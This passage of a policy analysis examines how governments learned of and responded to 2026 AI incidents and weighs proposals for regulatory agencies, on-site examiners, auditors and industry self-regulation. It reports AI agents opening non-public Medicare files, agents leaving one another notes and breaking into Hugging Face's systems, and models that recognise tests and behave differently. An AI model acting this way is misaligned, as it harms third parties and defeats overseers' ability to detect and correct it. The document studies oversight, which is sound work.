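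Outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "national security risks" who discovered the problem, when officials learned of it, or what Anthropic did to have the suspension lifted. The negotiations may have produced better safeguards. Officials may instead have concluded that the danger was smaller than they had feared, or they may have yielded to commercial pressure. Outsiders would see much the same result in each case.

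The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules. Their criticism matters for safety as well as constitutional principle, because other developers cannot learn from a private settlement what standard they have to meet. Companies also have good reason to seek the favor of officials who can suspend their products and negotiate their return.

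Officials can be justified in acting quickly and keeping some information secret. If a model has a dangerous hacking ability, it would remain available during a long public hearing, and a detailed explanation might help attackers. But the need for secrecy weakens once the danger has passed. Officials can act first and later publish a summary of the evidence and the conditions for lifting a suspension, leaving out technical details.

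Export controls are also poorly suited to many of the failures discussed earlier. They restrict who may receive a technology, so they give officials little basis for acting against a chatbot that gives Americans harmful medical advice. The June suspension shows that the US government can sometimes stop access to a model quickly, but it does not show that the government has a general power to correct unsafe models.

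### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. A government would want to check immediately whether the files contained patients' records, since "non-public" files may not.

OpenAI did not know about the access for at least 44 of those days. It then took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government, depending on when in August it discovered the access. A deadline for reporting incidents could have shortened only this second delay.

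California's 15-day limit for reporting critical incidents did not apply to OpenAI's notice to Australia. OpenAI would have met such a limit only if it discovered the access on 26 August or later, and it would have missed a 72-hour limit like New York's in any case. An Australian copy of California's law might not have covered the event at all, because of its requirement of death or injury.

The first delay can be shortened only if someone looks for unauthorised actions. OpenAI could search its agents' records more often, and the portal's operator could watch for unusual access to its files, although an agent's visit may look like any other. The operator does not need an AI law to do this, so the case is partly a failure of ordinary computer security, as well as of the developer's control over its agent.

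The company told the government about the access, so the government did not have to compel it to disclose anything. No penalty appears to have followed. The case gives little evidence of how well Australia could investigate a developer that chose to say nothing.

### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office began enforcing its rules by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Office's enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably too late, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

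The office asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. These companies had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires, or had not answered informal enquiries. Arab 48 later reported that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies about safety and security, but Euractiv and Mondaq connect that number with copyright, so the number of developers that had to answer safety questions may be much smaller. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had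 left some developers out because it was already in close dialogue with them.

The office used its mildest formal instrument, a "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a developer has a legal duty to answer but risks a fine for silence only after the Commission sends a second request. This is a sensible way to begin with companies that cooperate, but a developer that wants to delay can ignore the first request with little consequence.

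By then the Commission knew about the summer's break-ins. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* cites officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public. OpenAI made its role public a day after recognising its own agents, so the Commission had at most about a day's notice, and it came nine or ten days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Anthropic did not find its April break-in until July, so the Commission learned of that one about three months or more after it happened.

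The date of the AI Office's first formal questions about these incidents is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the office had sent such questions after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. But the report was based on remarks Virkkunen made that day about security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. The August letters covered the same subjects, so she may have been talking about those requests.

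The evidence from November is clearer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had described in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

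These are good questions, but about four months after OpenAI's first disclosure, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been. It may have needed to ask again because the companies kept finding more. Even so, its knowledge of the incidents came largely from the developers' own searches.

The companies might also argue that the AI Act does not apply to models they have not released. Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, traces this uncertainty to the way three of the Act's definitions combine. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. METR estimates that about 35 of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The AI Office could therefore ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed that model's risks, even if a court later decided that the Act did not cover the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

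No fine or order to restrict a model appears to have followed by early December. An open letter from the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by some members of the European Parliament and AI researchers, urges the EU to move from requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims. The letter does not show that a fine would be justified now, because the office must first establish which duty a developer broke. But it does identify the weakness of investigating only through written questions, since a developer can leave out what it has not noticed.

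### American inquiries after the Hugging Face intrusion

American authorities could have learned of the breach from Hugging Face by 16 July, five days after the break-in began, and of OpenAI's role by 21 July.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach in September, Axios reported. Senators can request documents and question executives in public, and a committee can issue subpoenas, but neither can fine a company or order it to change a model. Such an inquiry therefore works mainly by generating publicity and preparing legislation.

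On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, so the disclosure cannot have prompted the inquiry, although investigators may since have added the attack to their questions.

The FTC usually deals with harm to consumers, so its powers are not well suited to an attack on another company. It might have a clearer case if OpenAI had misled customers about its security, but the intrusion alone does not prove that it did.

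Criminal law is no easier to apply. Zhang observes that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes. But prosecutors normally have to prove intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The more promising questions are whether OpenAI's staff ignored clear warnings and whether any existing law makes that an offence.

Neither the Senate probe nor the FTC inquiry appears to have produced public findings by early December 2026, about four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of findings doesn't show that it has been inactive. Still, the most informative public accounts are those from Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR. OpenAI itself decided which training runs to pause and which controls to add.

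### Disclosure, speed and penalties

Authorities depended on developers for information much more in the agent cases than in the Grok case. Anyone could see Grok's images, and Ofcom contacted X five days after the surge began. An agent's break-in may be visible only in the records of the developer and the victim, and the victim may not recognise it. Australia had to wait 84 days for OpenAI to tell it. If a less candid company did not disclose such an incident, the authority might never open a case.

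The Commission has relied on developers' cooperation to get access to models and to learn of incidents. Earlier in the year it negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic over access, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the harder of the two to work with. The AI Office can now demand access for an evaluation, but written questions alone will not show whether it can use that power effectively.

Informal pressure seems to have worked faster than formal procedure. X restricted Grok three days after Ofcom's first contact, while the British and EU investigations were still undecided months later. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the formal investigations, because Ofcom and the Commission have to give X a chance to respond and establish that it broke the law before they can impose a fine. The June suspension also began with a formal legal power, but Commerce could suspend access first and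 negotiate afterwards, so formality alone does not explain the difference in speed.

None of the five cases is known to have led to a fine, yet X and SpaceXAI restricted Grok, and Anthropic suspended its models. The threat of a fine may still have mattered, because companies can change a product to avoid one. But the Commission fined X on 5 December 2025, less than four weeks before the surge of Grok images began. That fine was for other breaches, so the surge is only weak evidence that the fine failed to deter X, but the fine did not prompt the company to prepare for what Grok might do.

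These five cases are prominent ones, not a representative sample. They exclude incidents that nobody disclosed and problems that an authority settled before they became news, so authorities could typically learn of incidents faster or more slowly than these cases suggest. Several of the cases are also unfinished, and a strong decision against X or a successful evaluation by the AI Office would improve the record considerably.

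| Case | Who noticed first | Time until an authority knew | Power used | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | Users and outside researchers | At most 5 days from the surge | Investigations under British and EU online safety laws | New restrictions on Grok; both investigations undecided |
| Suspension of Anthropic's models | Unclear | Unclear | US export controls | Lifted within weeks |
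| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 84 days | None known | Government informed; no known penalty |
| AI Office's questions about break-ins | Hugging Face, then OpenAI; Anthropic for its own | 9 or 10 days for OpenAI's role; at least about three months for Anthropic's earliest | Requests for information | Further questions to both companies; no known penalty |
| US inquiries after the Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 5 days for the breach; at most 10 for OpenAI's role | Senate probe; FTC investigation that began earlier | No known published findings |

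## Proposals to build expertise inside government

In most of these cases, the authority knew little more about an incident than the developer had found and chosen to report. Many reformers therefore want governments to employ people who can examine models themselves. Reformers disagree about where these employees should work, who should pay for them and whether they should be able to stop a release.

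### A new agency

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the American lawyer Scherer (2016) presented one of the earliest detailed designs for an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. A developer would test its system under the agency's rules, then submit the source code, test results and any other safety information. The agency's own specialists would test the system again. They could limit a certificate to certain uses, and new versions of a certified system would go through a shorter procedure.

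Certification would be voluntary. Scherer feared that a power to ban products would stifle innovation, so he relied on developers seeking certification to reduce their liability in court. The agency could find out what a system does and judge it, but could compel developers only indirectly. Scherer accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, compulsory approval like that for drugs might be necessary.

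He also suggested that the agency might forbid developers to test uncertified systems on networked computers. Such a rule alone would have achieved little before the break-ins of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic already thought their agents were isolated. An inspector who checked the isolation might have found the fault. Other parts of the design suit language models less well, because a model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights and the source code reveals little.

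Ramzanali and Lenhart want an agency with a much broader remit. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect data. They argue that the United States has accumulated "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other purposes to new technology, much as hasty fixes leave programmers with problems to solve later. They want the agency's remit to be broad because AI depends on cloud services, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. But a broad remit can leave specialists with too much to cover, as the AI Office may find now that it also supervises many finished products. The bill announced in the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* instead proposed a federal office that would deal only with frontier models.

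A stricter option is an agency like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, has proposed one. Operators of commercial reactors in the United States need a licence from the commission, and they must show that the reactor is safe to get it. An AI agency could similarly require developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before they release a model or use it widely inside the company. This would fill the largest gap in American AI law, which gives no federal authority a general power to refuse a release.

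A licensing agency would find it difficult to decide what evidence to accept. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave if a pipe breaks, but no comparable theory exists for language models, and no feasible number of tests can demonstrate a very low failure rate. An agency that insisted on proof would refuse every frontier model, so to license any it would have to set its own, lower standard, and the value of its licence would depend almost entirely on that standard.

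### Hazard levels within six months

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have existing agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The work would fall to NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Developers currently define their own risk levels, even under the EU's code of practice, so a common scale would make companies easier to compare.

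Kelly draws on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much of each radioactive substance a site holds, which an inspector can measure. Nobody can measure an AI model's danger so directly. The computing used in training is easy to count but is a poor guide to what a model can do, and results on tests of hacking ability vary with how much computing the test allows. Biosafety levels are a closer comparison because experts assign them by judgement, but those experts can draw on long experience with each organism.

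Six months is also very short. In assessing a different federal plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that methods for evaluating severe risks and metrics for loss of control do not yet exist and will take years to build. The agencies could probably publish a provisional scale in time by adapting levels that developers already use, such as OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking. A provisional scale would be useful because every developer would have to strengthen its safeguards at the same point, but the agencies would have to keep revising it as testing improved.

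Kornbluh suggests keeping such deadlines from slipping by writing default rules into the law that take effect if an agency is late. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. A ban on burying the waste would take effect if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards on time, which gave industry a reason to want the standards finished. A default for AI might ban the release of models above a certain size until the hazard levels exist. In the EU, by contrast, companies got extra time when the standards for high-risk systems were late.

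A hard deadline can also produce hasty decisions. Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data.

### A statutory footing for UK AISI

Britain already has the experts but has given them no powers. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make developers' voluntary agreements binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers, but no such law has followed.

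In the United States, the Future of AI Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but the bill is about voluntary standards and would not oblige any developer to submit a model. A British law giving UK AISI a right of access would go further. With that right, UK AISI could have decided for itself whether Mythos 5.1 needed testing before release.

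Giving UK AISI legal powers might make developers less open with it. The institute has found dozens of weaknesses in safeguards by working with companies, which may share information more freely when doing so cannot lead to a fine. Parliament could give the institute a right to test AI systems and leave penalties to a separate regulator. American aviation has a similar division, with one agency investigating accidents and another enforcing the rules. But this separation would do little to reassure developers if they expected the institute to pass everything on to the regulator.

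A statute should also provide for outside inspection of the institute, because with a right to test more models, it would run more experiments like those of July 2026, in which its agents acted against outsiders.

### Pay, secondments and fees

Higher pay would help authorities hire people who can judge test results. Congress already lets the main bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than the ordinary civil-service scale, and the Future of AI Innovation Act would widen federal authority to hire AI specialists. Raising the pay of all 38 members of the AI Office's safety unit to the top of UK AISI's range for senior technical staff would cost roughly $2.5 million to $4.7 million a year, depending on their current salaries. The Commission could afford that, so the main obstacle is its staff rules. Even after that raise, a specialist would earn less than the lowest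 senior technical salary reported at the leading companies.

Secondments can bring in experts an authority could not hire permanently. An engineer on loan from a developer knows how its systems work and where tests are likely to miss something, but may hesitate to embarrass an employer they will soon return to.

Research on the similar problem of officials who later join industry gives mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who went on to defend companies had generally been more aggressive enforcers, perhaps to advertise their skill. The less reassuring patent finding is more relevant here because model evaluators, like patent examiners, might judge technical claims largely alone. The Future of AI Innovation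 Act would require audits of temporary fellows. A simpler precaution is to keep anyone on secondment away from their employer's models and those of its closest rivals.

Fees on developers could pay for these proposals without an annual vote on taxpayers' money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the FDA charges drug companies for reviews. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million a year, twice CAISSI's budget. But fees can make regulators depend on the industry's consent. The FDA negotiates its fees and review targets with drug companies every five years, before Congress renews them.

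Kornbluh wants the agency to have its own source of funds, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half, and its Trump-appointed acting director declined to request more money. Separate funding protects an agency from congressional inaction, but not from a hostile majority in Congress or from its own leadership.

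### Computing power and access

Public computing would let an authority run enough tests to find a model's limits. A panel advising California's governor recommends funding CalCompute, a planned public cloud service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The surcharge might not raise much. If companies paid auditors $50 million a year, a 10 per cent surcharge would raise $5 million. CalCompute is also meant to widen access to AI, so state examiners would need some of its computing capacity reserved for them.

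Developers will probably resist copying an unreleased model's weights to a government computer, because each copy increases the risk of theft. Much of the testing will therefore have to happen on the developer's own servers. A law could require the developer to provide the computing power for these tests, which might help more than a public supercomputer.

Guaranteed access would make authorities less dependent on what developers choose to disclose. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), a professional auditor, describes finding during an audit that a university's chatbot for general questions had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but did not officially record it, and no rule required them to. August wants inspections to cover test environments as well as released products. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework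 for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents.

Access to AI models is of limited use to a regulator without expertise. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can require transparency without being able to tell whether a system is transparent. The AI Office already has a legal right to examine models, so better pay and computing would help it more than further access rights. CAISI also needs money, but it would gain more from a right of access.

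### Lessons from banks

Bank supervision shows what can happen when regulators rely on companies' own measurements of risk. Banks must hold capital, a cushion against losses, in proportion to the riskiness of their loans. The international Basel II rules, agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. A lower estimate let a bank hold less capital and usually make more profit, so banks had a reason to be optimistic.

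*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German loan records by the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that banks' approved risk models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks charged higher interest on loans assessed with these models, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models indicated. Supervisors had the right to inspect the models but still approved estimates that were too low.

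In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes international bank capital rules, asked large banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers. It found that differences in judgement could move an outlying bank's capital ratio up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10 per cent benchmark. An AI authority could similarly give several developers the same model and ask each to rate its danger. Wide disagreement would show that their risk assessments were not comparable, even if the authority couldn't tell which was right.

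An AI regulator would find it harder to check developers' risk estimates than bank supervisors do to check banks' estimates. Borrowers default every year, so anyone with the records can eventually see whether a bank's estimates were too low. Attacks that kill many people are too rare to provide such a check. Bank regulators also had a simpler standard method to fall back on. In 2017 they agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure that method gives. There is no accepted standard method for measuring the danger of an AI model.

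### Inspectors on site

Kelly's framework would place federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities. It cites the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants as precedents. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, would also start with government examiners. It would let private verifiers assist them only once the verifier market is strong enough to resist capture, meaning undue influence by the inspected companies.

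The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They can walk around the plant, attend meetings and question staff without waiting for a written report. Resident inspectors were present at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the commission should have found the corrosion but had relied on inaccurate and incomplete information. The commission's inspector general found that staff had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to limit the cost to its owner.

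One serious failure shows that resident inspectors must also know what to look for and be willing to order an expensive shutdown. It isn't enough to judge whether they are effective overall, since nobody can count the accidents they prevented. Bank examiners have had similar difficulties. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor of finance, to review its supervision. He found that examiners deferred too much to bankers and were afraid to speak up.

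Before the Hugging Face attack, an examiner who did not answer to OpenAI's managers might have challenged the on-call staff's advice to let a suspicious run continue. Kelly's framework does not specify whether examiners could order a run to stop.

Examiners would also have to work much faster than nuclear inspectors. The corrosion at Davis-Besse took years to develop, whereas OpenAI's agents gained wide control of Hugging Face's systems within a day. Examiners would therefore need live monitoring and someone on duty at night. Nuclear inspectors can also check a reactor against its approved design, while a model changes with every round of training. But there are few leading developers. Ten examiners at each of five developers would cost about $15 million a year at $300,000 per person, which is more than CAISI's present budget but less than 1 per cent of what the FDA spends on regulating drugs.

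### Would the agency keep growing?

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that an AI regulator's scope would expand without obvious limit. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, answers that cost $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. At the slowest rate in his range, they would cost $37. A regulator that controlled every system above a fixed level of power would soon have to supervise many more companies and countries, and eventually ordinary computers and software.

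This is a strong objection to rules with fixed thresholds. For example, more developers will reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk as computing gets cheaper. The Commission can raise the threshold, but Hanson anticipates this reply. He thinks regulating only the most powerful systems might make sense if the danger is that AI escapes control, because stronger systems could restrain weaker ones. It makes less sense for misuse, since instructions for a biological weapon are no less dangerous once a better model exists.

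An agency could still be useful in the meantime. His figures measure the cost of using AI, but training a new frontier model may remain extremely expensive. An agency that examined only the leading developers would see new dangers first and could warn hospitals, software companies and other governments before cheaper models caught up, though it could not control those models later.

Hanson adds that regulation works best when it addresses concrete failures and worst when technology is changing quickly. The break-ins of 2026 are concrete failures, but the technology is still changing quickly. A commenter on the post replied that haste leads AI companies to make careless mistakes that existing knowledge could prevent. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are an example, and inspectors could look for such mistakes without new science.

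Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention the remark but don't give his reasons. Meta would be among the companies the regulator supervised.

### When the experts fall behind

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) raises the more fundamental problem that oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate the system. Rost compares six arrangements, from software that helps American judges with sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The sentencing software predicts reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers do. It is opaque mainly because its maker keeps the method secret, so disclosure would largely solve the problem. A frontier model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and Rost argues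 that even full access to its weights and training records does not solve this. If models become much more capable than the people examining them, hiring more experts will help less and less.

The comparison only modestly supports this argument, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. He made all the ratings alone, using a framework he designed, and acknowledges that the cases with the most capable systems also have the youngest or weakest institutions. Six cases are too few to tell whether the systems or the institutions explain the difference.

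Even if Rost is right, an authority can supervise a developer without understanding everything about its model. It can check whether a sandbox is connected to the internet, who received an alert and whether the off switch works. Rost's own ratings suggest that good institutional design matters more for correcting or stopping a system than for following its reasoning. Examiners could also use AI, as METR did with the Hugging Face transcripts, but they would have to consider whether that AI had misled them. His argument is therefore a good reason to build expertise now, while people can still check much of what models do, and to avoid rules that work only if examiners always understand the model.

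### Independence after the Supreme Court's rulings

American reformers also have to account for a recent Supreme Court decision on the president's power to dismiss agency leaders. For decades, Congress created agencies under boards whose members the president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the Court counted making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers. A strong AI regulator would need at least some of these powers. The dissent lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt, so the president could probably dismiss at will the leaders of an AI agency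 modeled on it.

The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let one of the central bank's governors argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). An AI agency could not count on similar treatment. Its technical staff might also be less secure, because the *Slaughter* opinion mentioned no exception for civil-service protections, as the law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the case was about commissioners, so it did not necessarily end those protections.

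Supporters of the ruling argue that officials with this much power should answer to an elected president. A president who wanted strict AI regulation could also replace a commissioner who blocked it. But if a president could fire an agency's head over the agency's judgement of a model, companies and voters would find it harder to believe that the judgement was purely technical.

Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that they must decide for themselves what the statute means. If a law required "adequate safeguards", a developer could ask a court to reject the agency's reading of "adequate". Judges still defer more to agencies on technical findings, such as how often a safeguard failed in tests, than on legal interpretation, and Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define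 a term.

In response to both rulings, Kornbluh proposes a statute with specific, mandatory duties. If the law required an agency to publish every evaluation within 60 days, for example, someone with the right to sue could ask a court to enforce the deadline, regardless of who ran the agency. CAISI had no such duty when it stopped publishing. However, detailed duties can become outdated, so Congress would do better to set obligations such as testing, publication and access in the statute and leave the test methods to the agency.

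President Trump could veto any such bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the next Congress. He thinks an AI bill could probably attract the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed, but overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. He thinks narrower measures with support in both parties, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, have better prospects.

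## Proposals to rely on auditors and industry bodies

Private organisations already do some of the work that a new agency would do. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, while CAISSI gets $10 million a year. METR's commitments may cover several years, but private money for evaluating models is evidently available.

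*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives a more general reason for putting the expertise outside government. It argues that even if a government could recruit top engineers, it would not give them the incentives and support to invent new ways of supervising AI. Developers can invent such methods but do so for corporate goals. Industry standards bodies have technical staff, but most are on loan from the companies that will adopt the standards, and nobody elected these bodies to decide what is fair or safe enough. Hadfield and Clark therefore want governments to set the goals and private organisations to compete over the methods. When they wrote the paper, Hadfield held posts at her university and OpenAI, and Clark worked at Anthropic.

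### Regulatory markets

In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a government first sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies and nonprofits then apply for licences as private regulators by showing that their methods achieve it. Every carmaker has to hire and pay a private regulator, but can choose which one and can switch. The private regulator might read data from the cars, look for risky behaviour and order changes, and the government can authorise it to collect fines. The government tracks accidents and suspends or revokes the licence of a private regulator whose clients have too many. Private regulators compete on cost and convenience, and the threat of losing the licence is supposed to keep them from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark do not discuss a power to stop a release, but a licence could grant one.

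The scheme would let a government with few specialists oversee five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. Smaller countries could also license a private regulator that a larger country had already checked, which might help the many governments that have no frontier developer and few evaluators.

A market of competing private regulators suits frontier models badly, however. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. With a thousand companies and ten private regulators, each regulator would have about a hundred clients and could afford to lose one. With five leading developers and five regulators, each regulator would have one client on average, and a strict one could lose all its income if its client left.

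Governments would also struggle to tell which licences to revoke. Catastrophes are rarer than car accidents, so a private regulator could oversee a frontier developer for years before one exposed its poor methods. The government would have to judge those methods directly, which takes expertise it had hoped not to need. The scheme is more promising for frequent harms, such as discrimination by recruitment software, where officials can compare results across many companies.

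### Auditors chosen by developers or designated by states

American states are trying something simpler. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. California will soon start designating and supervising the organisations that check AI risks there. Ramzanali and Lenhart consider such laws only slightly stronger than disclosure rules. Designation lets a state exclude auditors that are incompetent or too close to a developer. But if developers can still choose among the approved auditors, they can look for the most lenient one.

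Developers need a reason to use auditors if the law does not require it. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have given developers certified by a designated body a defence against some injury lawsuits, an incentive much like the one Scherer proposed for his agency. But under such a law, an injured person could lose a case because an auditor had missed something. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei's November 2026 proposals for federal law would keep companies liable for injuries even when they comply with the safety rules.

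The panel that advised Governor Newsom wants licensed auditors, paid by AI companies, to oversee developers continuously. The case for continuous oversight is strong. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes on 12 May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face about 60 days later. An annual inspection on a random date would have had about a 16 per cent chance of falling within those 60 days, and the inspector would still have had to notice the notes.

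In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, covered 473 factories, about half of which kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

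Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. An audit of an AI model is also harder to check than a measurement of chimney smoke, because two competent evaluators may reasonably test different things. Still, many of the Gujarat auditors knew how to take a correct reading and reported a false one, so hiring more skilled auditors would not have solved the problem. A state could copy part of the remedy by paying a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the first evaluator's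 tests.

### An industry body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 that the AI industry have a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American stockbrokers. The chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea.

FINRA is a private nonprofit, but almost every American brokerage that deals with the public has to join it. Members' fees pay for its staff, who write rules, inspect firms and can fine them or bar individuals from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Under this model, AI developers would pay for the evaluators, but the industry body would hire them and see their results. That body could stop a release only if Congress made membership compulsory and gave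 it that power.

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that self-regulation works for brokers only because of the law behind it. FINRA enforces statutes that Congress has been passing since the 1930s, and the courts have tied its authority closely to the SEC's supervision. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The United States has neither a comparable body of AI law nor an agency to supervise, so Congress would have to create both before a similar body for AI could do the same job.

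FINRA's performance is also disputed. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. A 2019 study by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru gives this criticism some support. It found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm. A stricter regulator could have barred more of them. But the researchers used records that FINRA makes public, and nobody has published comparable records for AI developers. The study also cannot show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA.

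An AI body would probably be weaker than FINRA because it would have so few members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can discipline one without risking its finances. If five developers split an AI body's costs equally, it would lose a fifth of its budget if one left. The developers would also know more about their models than the body's staff, unless the body could match their pay.

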